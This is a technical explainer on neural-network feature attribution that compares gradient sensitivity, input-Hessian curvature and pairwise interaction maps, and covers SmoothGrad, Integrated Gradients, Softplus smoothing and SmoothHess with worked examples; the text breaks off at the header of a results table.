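# Agreement and Disagreement among Feature Attribution Measures in Neural Networks

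## What sensitivity, curvature and interaction each say about a network's output

Feature attribution techniques relate a machine-learning model's output to the separate components, or features, of its input. Features can be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table of loan applicants. An attribution method gives every feature a score. The set of scores is called a map, and for images people usually draw it over the picture as a heatmap.

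Attribution scores can measure different quantities. Sensitivity is the slope of the output as one feature changes. Curvature is the rate at which that slope changes as the same feature changes. Pairwise interaction is the change in one feature's slope when another feature changes. A network has all three at every input, and a feature that scores high on one need not score high on the others.

### Choosing the number to explain

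Attribution methods treat a trained neural network as a fixed function with constant weights, so only the input varies. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, write the model as a function from a list of numbers to one number. A classifier returns a score for every class, so anyone computing an attribution map must first choose a single output to explain, usually a logit, a probability or the loss.

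The last layer of a classifier produces the logits, one unbounded score z per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The loss is the penalty that training reduces. The most common one, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. With two classes, logits of 5 and 3 give the first class a probability of about 0.88. Logits of 105 and 103 give exactly the same probability and the same loss.

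A map of a logit's slopes can change even when the network's predictions don't. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all probabilities and losses unchanged. But it also adds that function's slopes, which can be anything, to the slopes of each logit. Second derivatives change in the same way.

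Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how the slopes relate. For a feature x, their result comes to

∂p_c/∂x = p_c (∂z_c/∂x − Σₖ pₖ ∂zₖ/∂x)

so the slope of a probability depends on how much faster the feature raises that class's logit than it raises the logits on average. A pixel that lifts every logit at the same steep rate gets a high score on the logit map and zero on the probability map. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, partly for this reason. They grant that the slopes of a probability shrink towards zero when the network is nearly certain, which is a real nuisance, because trained classifiers often are. Practice is mixed: *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that attribution methods generally lack a clear distinction between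 the two outputs, and reports that the performance of gradient-based methods fluctuates significantly between them.

Loss and probability are more closely related. The gradient of the loss is the gradient of the correct class's probability multiplied by −1/p, so on a single image the two first-order maps are identical after dropping signs and rescaling. Their curvature maps can still differ, because differentiating the logarithm twice adds a term, the squared slope of log p. Anyone comparing a first-order map with a second-order one therefore has to check that both explain the same output.

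### The gradient and the input Hessian

Write the features as x₁ to xₙ and the explained output as f. The gradient is the list of first derivatives, gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ. The input Hessian is the n-by-n table of second derivatives, Hᵢⱼ = ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. (Elsewhere in deep learning "the Hessian" usually means the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, which is a different object.)

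The diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ is the curvature of feature i. An off-diagonal entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope in i changes as j changes. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) defines pairwise interaction as this rate. For a smooth function, the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so Hᵢⱼ equals Hⱼᵢ.

The second-order Taylor expansion combines these derivatives into an estimate of the output after a small step Δ away from the current input:

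f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ gᵢΔᵢ + ½ Σᵢ HᵢᵢΔᵢ² + Σᵢ<ⱼ HᵢⱼΔᵢΔⱼ

The gradient term adds up the change in output each feature would cause if the output's slope stayed constant. The diagonal term corrects for changes in that slope, one feature at a time. Each correction depends on the square of the feature's step, so it has the same sign whichever direction the feature moves. For each pair of features, counted once, the interaction term adds the effect of moving both together beyond the sum of moving each alone.

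*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) splits the Hessian this way, into a diagonal "independent" part and an "interactive" remainder. Each interaction belongs to a pair of features, so a map with one score per feature needs a rule for assigning interactions to individual features. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (FFCA; Najafi, Luo and Liu, 2025), which reports all of these scores side by side, gives each feature the sum of the absolute values of its interactions with every other feature.

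Halving the change in the input halves the gradient term and quarters the curvature and interaction terms, so sensitivity dominates for very small changes wherever it is not zero. The scores also have different units (output per unit of input for sensitivity, output per unit of input squared for the other two), so a curvature of 4 cannot be meaningfully compared with a slope of 3. We can still compare which features score high on each map.

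### A worked example with four features

Take the function

f = 3a + 2b² + 4cd

at the point a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, d = 0, where its value is 3. The first derivatives are 3, 4b, 4d and 4c, which gives a gradient of (3, 0, 0, 4). The only non-zero entries in the Hessian are the curvature of b, which is 4, and the interaction between c and d, which is also 4.

| Feature | Sensitivity | Curvature | Interaction |
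|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| d | 4 | 0 | 4 |

So a appears only in the first-order map, b only in the curvature map and c only in the interaction map, while d appears in two of them. The Taylor expansion is exact here, because the function has no powers higher than two:

f = 3 + 3Δa + 4Δd + 2Δb² + 4ΔcΔd

Feature b is at the bottom of a parabola, so its slope is zero, but moving it by 1 in either direction raises the output from 3 to 5. Raising only feature c from 1 to 2 leaves the output at 3, because d is zero. Raising only d from 0 to 1 brings the output to 7. Doing both brings it to 11, and the extra 4 is the interaction. Someone who had only the first-order map would wrongly conclude that b and c were irrelevant.

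These zeros depend on the input point as well as the function. At a = b = c = d = 1 the gradient is (3, 4, 4, 4), so b and c now appear in the first-order map, although the Hessian has not changed. If a feature has strong curvature or strong interactions, its slope varies across inputs and will rarely be exactly zero at a given one. Some overlap between the maps is therefore normal.

Sensitivity and curvature can rank a trained network's inputs differently. Najafi and colleagues trained a network on synthetic loan data in which both young and old applicants carry extra risk. Annual income had an average absolute slope of 18.1 and an average absolute curvature of 0.10. Age had a slope of only 4.3 but the largest curvature, 6.0.

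Interactions are more intuitive in language. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) examines the sentence "this movie was not bad", which one sentiment model classed as positive with 98.2% confidence. In that model, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction even though "bad" is a negative word. A list of single-word scores can't express this interaction.

Janizek and colleagues also give an example in which local derivatives miss an interaction. Their network has two on/off inputs and a high output only when exactly one of them is on. The two features clearly interact, but the network's surface is flat around each of the four possible input combinations, so the Hessian there is zero. A zero in the Hessian therefore rules out an interaction only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. The method they propose finds the interaction by accumulating second derivatives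 along a path to the input from a baseline, a reference input such as all zeros.

### ReLU units and convolution

Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which take a weighted sum z of their inputs and output max(0, z). Unlike a polynomial of degree two or higher, a logit built from these units is piecewise linear, so its input Hessian is zero almost everywhere. Curvature and interaction maps therefore require smoothing the logit first.

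Many image classifiers are also convolutional. A convolutional layer applies one small grid of weights, for example 3 by 3, at every position in the image. Each output depends on a small patch of pixels, and neighbouring outputs share most of their pixels. The next layer does the same to the outputs of the previous one, so a unit deep in the network depends on a large region of the image. A pixel can affect the logit only through units whose regions contain it, so its slope, curvature and interactions all arise through those units.

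### Measures, methods and models

Two maps of the same image can differ because they show different measures, come from different methods, or belong to different networks. People call all three "disagreement", but a finding about one does not apply to the others.

The table above compares different measures on one model. The sensitivity map (3, 0, 0, 4) and the curvature map (0, 4, 0, 0) have no nonzero entries in the same position, yet both are correct. The difference between them gives information about the shape of f.

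In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They then confirmed the problem with six methods on four datasets. But these methods estimate different quantities, since some return slopes and others return contributions, which divide up the difference between the output and its value at a baseline.

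A single method can give different attributions for the same input. Sarpong and Commey apply Integrated Gradients to f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies each component by that feature's change from the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature receives 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ receives 0 and x₂ receives 1. Both results are valid because they measure changes from different baselines.

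Torop and colleagues give a clearer example of two methods producing different estimates of the same measure. They trained a ReLU network on a toy problem in which the interaction between two features is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant, then estimated the Hessian entry for those features at the point where the quadrants meet. Averaging over random nearby inputs gave about 2.5, the mean of the four values, at nearly every averaging width. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve gave 2.5 only within a narrow range of settings. Both methods estimated the same entry for the same network, so the difference comes from the smoothing.

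Comparing one measure across different models shows how training affects the features it ranks highest. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in sources of randomness such as the initial weights or the order of the data. They kept models of similar accuracy and compared the highest-scoring features wherever two models predicted the same class. The overlap was generally lowest when the initial weights varied, though the differences between sources of randomness were smaller on image data. Low overlap suggests that the networks may rely on different features, but it does not show whether sensitivity and curvature agree within any one network.

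Sarpong and Commey propose that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their settings. This rule extends to comparing measures. If the first-order map comes from the original ReLU network and the curvature map from a smoothed copy, or if one is computed for a logit and the other for a loss, a difference between them may have nothing to do with curvature.

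Agreement between scores needs the same scrutiny. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used three attribution methods to rank 116 internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small on a sentiment task. The rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. But when they altered the features directly, the rankings correlated with the size of the effect on the model's output at 0.28 at most, and did not significantly predict the direction of the effect. The test is not entirely clean, because the methods explained a small classifier trained on those features while the interventions acted on the language model itself. It also compares methods, whereas the maps discussed here compare measures. Still, the results show that scores can agree with each other much better than they agree with what the model does.

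Sensitivity, curvature and interaction maps of one photograph may all highlight the same patch of background. Najafi and colleagues found roughly this in a convolutional network trained on pictures of birds, and took the agreement as added support for their view that the network relied on the background. The four-feature function shows that such maps can differ. But they are also derivatives of a single function at a single input, often after the same smoothing, so it is unclear whether three similar maps count as three pieces of evidence or one.

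## Computing the first-order map

A first-order map can take as little as one forward and one backward pass through the network, so it requires the least computation of the three. The user still has many choices to make, and two people can publish quite different "gradient maps" of the same photograph. Some of these choices also let curvature affect a map that should show only slopes.

### From slopes to a picture

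*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes the usual method for image classifiers. If a logit were a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would show how much that pixel mattered. Although a deep network is nonlinear, its logit behaves roughly like a weighted sum close to a given image, with the slopes gᵢ as weights. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds all the slopes in one pass from the output back to the pixels. The pixels with the steepest slopes need the smallest change to move the logit by a given amount.

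Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the logit rather than the probability. They justified this choice for a related task, generating an image that maximises a class, where an optimiser can raise the class's probability just by lowering the other classes' logits. When the goal is to explain a prediction, this dependence on the other classes can also favour using the probability, because the user may want to see evidence against the alternatives.

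The user must also decide whether to keep the slope's sign, which is positive when brightening the pixel raises the logit. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that signed slopes were informative on handwritten digits, which are always white, while absolute values gave clearer pictures on ordinary photographs. This may be because a dark ball on a bright background produces negative slopes and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, although both are evidence for "ball". However, an absolute map does not separate evidence for the class from evidence against it, so Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left such maps out of their comparison in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

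A colour pixel has three slopes, one for each channel, but the map shows only one number per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value. Ancona and colleagues work with contributions and add the three signed scores. With slopes of 0.5 for red, −0.5 for green and 0 for blue, the largest absolute value is 0.5 and the signed sum is 0. The signed sum is the slope when all three channels increase equally, so it can miss a pixel whose hue affects the output. It is still the natural rule for contributions because it preserves their total.

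A few pixels usually have far steeper slopes than the rest, and without a cap on the scores the picture can come out almost black. Smilkov and colleagues set the cap at the 99th percentile.

### Noise and SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps of photographs look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspect that the slopes themselves fluctuate over tiny distances. They followed one pixel while adding noise too faint for a person to notice, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. The pixel's slopes changed substantially anyway. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over m noisy copies of the image:

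SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/m) Σₖ gᵢ(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

*SmoothGrad* recommends a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and reports little change beyond 50 copies. The evidence that smoothing helps comes from visual inspection of 200 images, in which the smoothed maps looked more coherent. There was no correct map to compare them with, so the inspection could not show whether they were also more accurate. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the remaining noise to copies whose values fall outside the valid range, and gives the probability of such values as up to 12.6%.

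Some versions, including the formula that Sarpong and Commey give, average the absolute slopes instead. Sarpong and Commey point out that this is a different kind of quantity from the signed average, which is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model whose output is the network's output averaged over the same noise. The absolute average is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

Averaging absolute slopes instead of signed ones can seriously distort a comparison of slopes with curvature. For example, f = 2b² has slope 4b, which is zero at b = 0. Under noise, the signed slopes cancel and SmoothGrad gives 0, but the absolute slopes average about 3.2σ, all of it from curvature. It is therefore safer to average the signed slopes before taking the absolute value.

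The raw gradient is suitable for studying very small changes to one input. SmoothGrad is suitable when the raw map is too erratic to read, or when the curvature map comes from a network smoothed with the same noise.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Ancona and colleagues use a linear model to separate two meanings of importance, the effect of changing an input and the input's contribution to the current output. Two investments, x₁ and x₂, grow into a total capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ after ten years. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is better put into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. The rankings are opposite but both correct, since each uses a different meaning of importance.

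Multiplying each slope by its feature's value gives the simplest contribution score, gradient times input:

GIᵢ(x) = xᵢ gᵢ(x)

The score is in units of output, and it is exact for the investments because their slopes are constant. For f = 2b² at b = 1, the score is 4, but moving b from 0 to 1 raises the output by only 2.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) gives the nonlinear example f = sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at (0, 0), where the output is 1. The slopes are cos(0) = 1 for x₁ and −sin(0) = 0 for x₂, so the output is sensitive only to x₁. Yet the whole output comes from x₂, because sin(0) = 0 and cos(0) = 1. This attribution assumes a baseline where both terms are zero, such as (0, π/2). If the baseline is (0, 0), neither feature differs from it, so both contributions are 0. Gradient times input also gives 0 for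 both.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, show the same split in a trained network. They trained it on data generated from Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, where X₁ has mean 0 and X₂ has mean 2. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad gave X₁ and X₂ scores close to 1 in every test case, regardless of the features' values. Gradient times input recovered the expected spread of contributions, with X₂ contributing about 2 on average. They argue that this split explains much of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues reported.

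Gradient times input also depends on how the data represent absence. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a convolutional network to judge whether circular or square frames covered more of an image, with frame pixels set to 1 and all others to 0. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer so that every prediction stayed the same. The raw gradient map did not change, but the bodies of the frames vanished from the gradient-times-input map because their pixels were now zero. Gradient times input therefore suits nearly linear models in which zero means absence, such as a model of word counts.

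### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

A feature can have a large effect on the output even where the gradient with respect to it is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the one-unit network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.4, which is 20% of the distance from 0 to 2, gives only about 0.006.

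As a sensitivity, the zero is right, since small changes at x = 2 do nothing. As a contribution it is wrong, because raising x from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients fixes this by averaging the slope along the line from the baseline x′:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

From 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. With several features, the scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points, and advise checking that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). With a baseline of zero, evaluating the gradient only at the end of the line gives gradient times input.

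The method suits questions about why the network's output differs from its output on a meaningful reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. With that baseline, any black pixel gets an attribution of zero, even if it is part of the object being classified, such as a black ball.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argue that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and give four sets of axioms that each uniquely identify the method. Axioms don't settle every case, though. For the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, Integrated Gradients gives x₁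 all the credit at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order of adding the features, split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

Integrated Gradients is a poor choice for the first-order map in a comparison with curvature. For f = 2b² and a baseline of zero it gives b a score of 2b², which comes entirely from the bending of the function. The raw gradient or signed SmoothGrad keeps the two measures apart. (Integrated Hessians, the path method of Janizek and colleagues, is the closer partner for Integrated Gradients.)

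### Why one score per feature cannot predict every removal

Ancona and colleagues examined whether contributions predict the effect of removing features. A method has the property they call Sensitivity-n if setting any group of n features to zero lowers the output by the sum of those features' scores. Despite its name, the property concerns contributions. They examined gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, two related backpropagation rules, and occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records the drop in output. They conclude that none of these methods has the property for every n unless the model behaves linearly, in which case all of them give the same scores.

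Even with two features, there may not be scores that match the effect of every removal. Take f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1, so each score would have to be 1. Setting both to zero also lowers the output by 1, so the scores would have to add up to 1, which is impossible if each is 1. Occlusion gives (1, 1), which matches the single removals, while Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2), as worked out earlier, which matches the joint removal. The problem gets worse in larger models, since ten features form 1,023 different groups but have only ten scores.

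The proof assumes that every nonlinear model contains a pair of features like this, but some do not. For f = x₁² + x₂², occlusion and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both give scores of x₁² and x₂², which exactly predict the effect of removing any set of features. Curvature within a single feature does not make these scores inaccurate, but interactions between features do, which is a good reason to map interactions separately.

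In trained networks, the better method depends on how many features are removed. Ancona and colleagues removed random groups of features, 100 of each size, and compared each group's summed scores with the actual change in output. Occlusion was more accurate for small groups, but its accuracy fell as the groups grew, and they recommend Integrated Gradients or the backpropagation rules for the combined effects of many features. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods gave the same scores and predicted the effects of removal almost perfectly, because the network was close to linear.

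### Averaging over a dataset

Everything so far explains one input. FFCA summarises a feature's slope over a whole dataset with two scores:

Impactᵢ = the mean of |gᵢ| over the inputs

Volatilityᵢ = the variance of gᵢ over the inputs

On California Housing, a standard dataset of house prices, Najafi and colleagues report that Impact correlates at 0.98 with gradient importance and at 0.96 with the average absolute value of SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values. If gradient importance is the usual average size of the gradient, the first correlation compares two nearly identical measures. SHAP differs more from Impact because it measures contributions rather than sensitivity, but FFCA first rescales every feature to the same range and distribution. In a linear model with features rescaled this way, a feature's average absolute contribution is the size of its slope times a constant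 shared by all features, so the correlation would be exactly 1. The high SHAP correlation is therefore some evidence that the code works, but it does not show that sensitivity and contribution agree on individual houses.

The four-feature function f = 3a + 2b² + 4cd shows what the average hides. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1:

| Feature | Slope | Impact | Volatility |
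|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| b | 4b | 3.2 | 16 |
| c | 4d | 3.2 | 16 |
| d | 4c | 3.2 | 16 |

The four features have nearly equal Impact. Volatility uses only first derivatives but detects second-order behaviour, so it separates a, whose slope never changes, from the other three. It cannot separate b, whose slope changes because of curvature, from c and d, whose slopes change because of their interaction.

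One of FFCA's loan experiments shows the same thing in trained networks. Length of credit history and loan purpose had similar Impact (7.0 and 7.2), but the score for credit history came from its interaction with the number of recent credit inquiries. When Najafi and colleagues generated new data without the inquiries and trained a new network, the Impact of credit history fell to 0.3, while that of loan purpose fell only to 6.8.

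Volatility can also mislead readers who take it to describe the data. Another loan dataset was designed so that the debt-to-income ratio was harmful for personal loans and neutral for business loans. The ratio's Impact was 20.8 and its Volatility was 2.3, which means a standard deviation of only about 1.5. The network's slope hardly varied between applicants, although it should have been zero for every business loan. Either business loans were very rare in the sample or the network had not learned the exemption.

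Averages are even harder to interpret for image classifiers. FFCA explains the largest logit of each input, so an average over images of different classes mixes the slopes of different outputs. A pixel's position also has no fixed meaning, because the same pixel may show a beak in one photograph and sky in another. An averaged map can show that a network responds more to the edges of the frame than to its centre, but identifying which object it responds to requires looking at single images.

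## Measuring curvature in piecewise linear networks

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an input to reduce their fluctuations. Curvature needs smoothing to be measurable at all, because a ReLU network's logit is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives with respect to the input are zero wherever they are defined.

### Why the Hessian of a logit is zero

A ReLU unit has slope 0 when its weighted sum z is negative and slope 1 when z is positive, with a kink in its graph at z = 0, where the slope jumps. Weighted sums and compositions of piecewise linear functions are also piecewise linear, so the whole network is piecewise linear. Torop and colleagues describe how the network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, a logit has the form v·x + a, where v and a are constant.

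Inside a region the gradient is the constant v, so every entry of the Hessian is zero. The Hessian does not exist on the borders between regions, but borders have no volume, so a photograph practically never lies exactly on one. In this sense, the Hessian is "zero almost everywhere".

A ReLU network can still bend, but only at the kinks between its straight segments. It could imitate 2b² very closely with many short segments. Its slope would rise from segment to segment much as 4b does, but its curvature would be 0 on every segment instead of 4. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) represents the bending at the kinks by using a Dirac delta as ReLU's second derivative. This is an infinitely narrow and tall spike at z = 0 with an area of 1. A curvature map therefore needs either another source of bending or a way to spread out the spikes.

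### Curvature from the softmax

If the explained output is a probability or a loss, the softmax adds a bend of its own. *TASTE* (2026), a method for detecting inputs unlike the training data, uses this to compute the Laplacian, the sum of all the curvatures. For a single feature the chain rule gives

∂²p_c/∂xᵢ² = Σₖ Σₗ (∂²p_c/∂zₖ∂zₗ) (∂zₖ/∂xᵢ) (∂zₗ/∂xᵢ)

Each term combines a known derivative of the softmax with first-order slopes of the logits, so the calculation requires neither smoothing nor second-order backpropagation. With two classes it simplifies to

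∂²p₁/∂xᵢ² = p₁(1 − p₁)(1 − 2p₁) (∂z₁/∂xᵢ − ∂z₂/∂xᵢ)²

The factor in front is the same for every pixel, so unless it is zero, the curvature map ranks pixels exactly as the sensitivity map of the same probability does, whatever the network has learned. The curvature map correctly describes the probability's curvature, but it contains no information about bending inside the network. The Hessian of the softmax loss is also built from first-order slopes. For a regression output, which has no softmax, the Laplacian is zero, and *TASTE* lets users omit it.

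### Curvature from Softplus units

A common remedy is to replace every ReLU with Softplus, a smooth curve that stays close to it:

s_β(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

The weights stay the same, and Janizek and colleagues note that the swap needs no retraining. (Their printed formula has −βz in the exponent, a slip that would make the curve fall instead of rise.) The slope of Softplus climbs smoothly from 0 to 1, and its second derivative is a bump centred on the old kink:

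s_β″(z) = β exp(βz) / (1 + exp(βz))²

The bump has a height of β/4 and an area of 1, since the slope always rises by 1 in total. A larger β makes it taller and narrower, and closer to the spike of a true ReLU. This matters more than it may seem, because β determines which units contribute to the curvature map. Here is the second derivative for a unit close to its kink and another further away:

| Weighted sum z | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
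|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.0005 | 0.000 |

At β = 1, the two units contribute about equally. At β = 10, the nearer unit contributes more than 4,000 times as much as the other, and at β = 100, both contribute almost nothing.

Softplus also shifts the network's outputs because it lies above ReLU everywhere, with a gap of (log 2)/β at the kink. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) shows that the shift accumulates with depth. A chain of n Softplus units turns an input of 0 into log(n + 1)/β, which is 3.9 for 50 units with β = 1. The paper's centred Softplus, designed for networks trained with it from the start, subtracts (log 2)/β from each unit's output so that 0 stays 0. In a network trained with ReLU, the centred version instead lies below ReLU when z is large.

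Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) report that Softplus gave noisy interaction patterns on photographs. Their method for finding groups of interacting pixels, *H-Sets*, uses another smooth approximation with its own smoothing parameter.

### Curvature from averaging over noise

SmoothHess leaves the units alone and smooths the output. Torop and colleagues average the network over Gaussian noise,

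h(x) = E[f(x + δ)], with each δᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

and take the Hessian of h. This is the same smoothed model whose gradient is SmoothGrad, so the slopes and the curvatures belong to one function.

Averaging the ordinary Hessian over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does with gradients, gives zero because every copy falls inside some linear region, where the Hessian is zero. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) gives a one-line example of the curvature this misses. Let F(s) be the average of ReLU(z + s), where z is random with density p. The slope of F is the share of copies for which z + s is positive. As s increases, more copies cross the kink, and the share grows at the rate p(−s), so F″(s) = p(−s). The average of the ordinary second derivatives leaves out these crossings, which are the only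 source of curvature.

Stein's lemma, a result from statistics, provides a way round the problem. For Gaussian noise and a function u without jumps,

E[δⱼ u(δ)] = σ² E[∂u/∂δⱼ]

which is a form of integration by parts. The derivation of SmoothHess then has three steps.

1. Write the average as an integral, h(x) = ∫ f(z) q(z − x) dz, where q is the density of the noise. The input x now appears only inside q, which is smooth. Differentiating q twice gives Hᵢⱼ = E[f(x + δ)(δᵢδⱼ/σ⁴ − 1ᵢⱼ/σ²)], where 1ᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise.
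2. Apply Stein's lemma to u(δ) = δᵢ f(x + δ). By the product rule, E[δᵢδⱼ f(x + δ)] = σ² 1ᵢⱼ E[f(x + δ)] + σ² E[δᵢ gⱼ(x + δ)].
3. Divide by σ⁴ and substitute into the first formula. The terms with 1ᵢⱼ cancel, leaving

Hᵢⱼ = E[δᵢ gⱼ(x + δ)] / σ²

The right-hand side contains only gradients. Stein's lemma does not apply to gⱼ, because gⱼ jumps at the kinks. If it did, applying it again would turn the right-hand side into the average of the ordinary Hessians.

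The estimate of Hᵢⱼ is the average of δᵢ gⱼ(x + δ)/σ² over m noise vectors δ. The (i, j) and (j, i) estimates can differ in a finite sample, so the final step is to average them. The paper's pseudocode adds the two entries without halving the sum, which doubles the whole Hessian. The formula can be interpreted as a regression that fits a line to the slope in feature j against random nudges to feature i. For a single ReLU at its kink, the slope is 1 after a positive nudge and 0 after a negative one, and the formula gives 0.40/σ. This is the density of the noise at zero, which agrees with the one-unit example.

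Sampling error can make a curvature map misleading. If the slope gᵢ is constant over the neighbourhood, the true curvature is zero, but the estimate has a standard error of |gᵢ|/(σ√m), which is about 3 for a slope of 1, σ = 0.01 and m = 1,000 samples. The error is largest for the pixels with the steepest slopes, so a curvature map from too few samples looks like a sensitivity map. Torop and colleagues suggest pairing each noise vector δ with its mirror image −δ, which they found can speed up convergence. For a constant slope, this removes the error because the two halves of each pair cancel exactly.

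### Three smooth functions, three answers

The softmax, Softplus and noise averaging are not three estimates of one hidden quantity. Each gives the curvature of a different function. Take a one-unit network whose logit is ReLU(x), with the other class's logit fixed at 0, and look at x = 1:

| Function | Curvature at x = 1 |
|---|---|
| The logit itself | 0 |
| The class probability | −0.09 |
| The logit with Softplus, β = 1 | 0.20 |
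| The logit with Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 |
| The logit averaged over noise, σ = 0.5 | 0.11 |

Even the sign of the curvature varies, since the smoothed logits bend upwards because of the kink at 0, while the probability bends downwards as it levels off towards 1. All five numbers are correct, so a curvature map is hard to interpret unless its caption specifies the function and the smoothing setting.

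### Uneven smoothing and the Four Quadrant test

Softplus and noise averaging smooth a single ReLU unit in nearly the same way. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) proved in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that the gradient of a Softplus unit equals the ReLU gradient averaged over noise from a nearly normal distribution. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) also treats Softplus as an efficient approximation to a ReLU smoothed with a Gaussian.

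However, the match depends on the unit's weights. Input noise of width σ moves the weighted sum by about σ times the length of the unit's weight vector, so reproducing the same noise in every unit would take a different β for each. A single β for the whole network corresponds to different noise widths in different units. The proof also no longer applies in deeper layers, because their inputs are the smoothed outputs of earlier layers.

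Torop and colleagues compared SmoothHess with Softplus on the toy problem described earlier, which they call the Four Quadrant test. Its inputs run from −2 to 2, and the network had learned the target almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 0.0001. SmoothHess gave the mean interaction of 2.5 for every noise variance from about 0.003 up to the largest tested, 1. Softplus did so only at some values of β between 100 and about 3,000, in a tested range of 0.1 to 10,000. Gaussian noise gives equal weight to all points at the same distance from the input, which Softplus does not guarantee.

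The mean of 2.5 is the right answer only if the user wants to weight the quadrants equally. No quadrant has an interaction of 2.5, and one has an interaction of the opposite sign. The test shows that the user knows what SmoothHess has averaged, which is harder to say of Softplus.

A companion test in the same paper uses a target with curvature. Within 0.6 of the centre, the target is ½x₁² + x₁x₂, so the curvature of x₁ is 1. From 0.6 to 1.2 it is x₁x₂, so that curvature is 0, and beyond 1.2 it is −5x₁x₂. As the noise widened, SmoothHess first gave about 1 for both the curvature of x₁ and the interaction. The curvature then fell towards 0, and later the interaction fell towards −5. The Softplus Hessian did not show this sequence as β decreased. This evidence is weaker because the target jumps at the borders between zones, so no continuous network can fit it exactly.

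### What the Hessian adds to a prediction

Torop and colleagues also tested the two Hessians on real classifiers, after tuning both methods on separate validation images. In one test, they measured local prediction error by adding the first-order and second-order Taylor terms to the output at an image, then comparing the result with the original ReLU network's output at random points within a given radius. The table shows the mean squared error for the predicted class's logit on 100 small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, using ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional classifier.

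| Approximation | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
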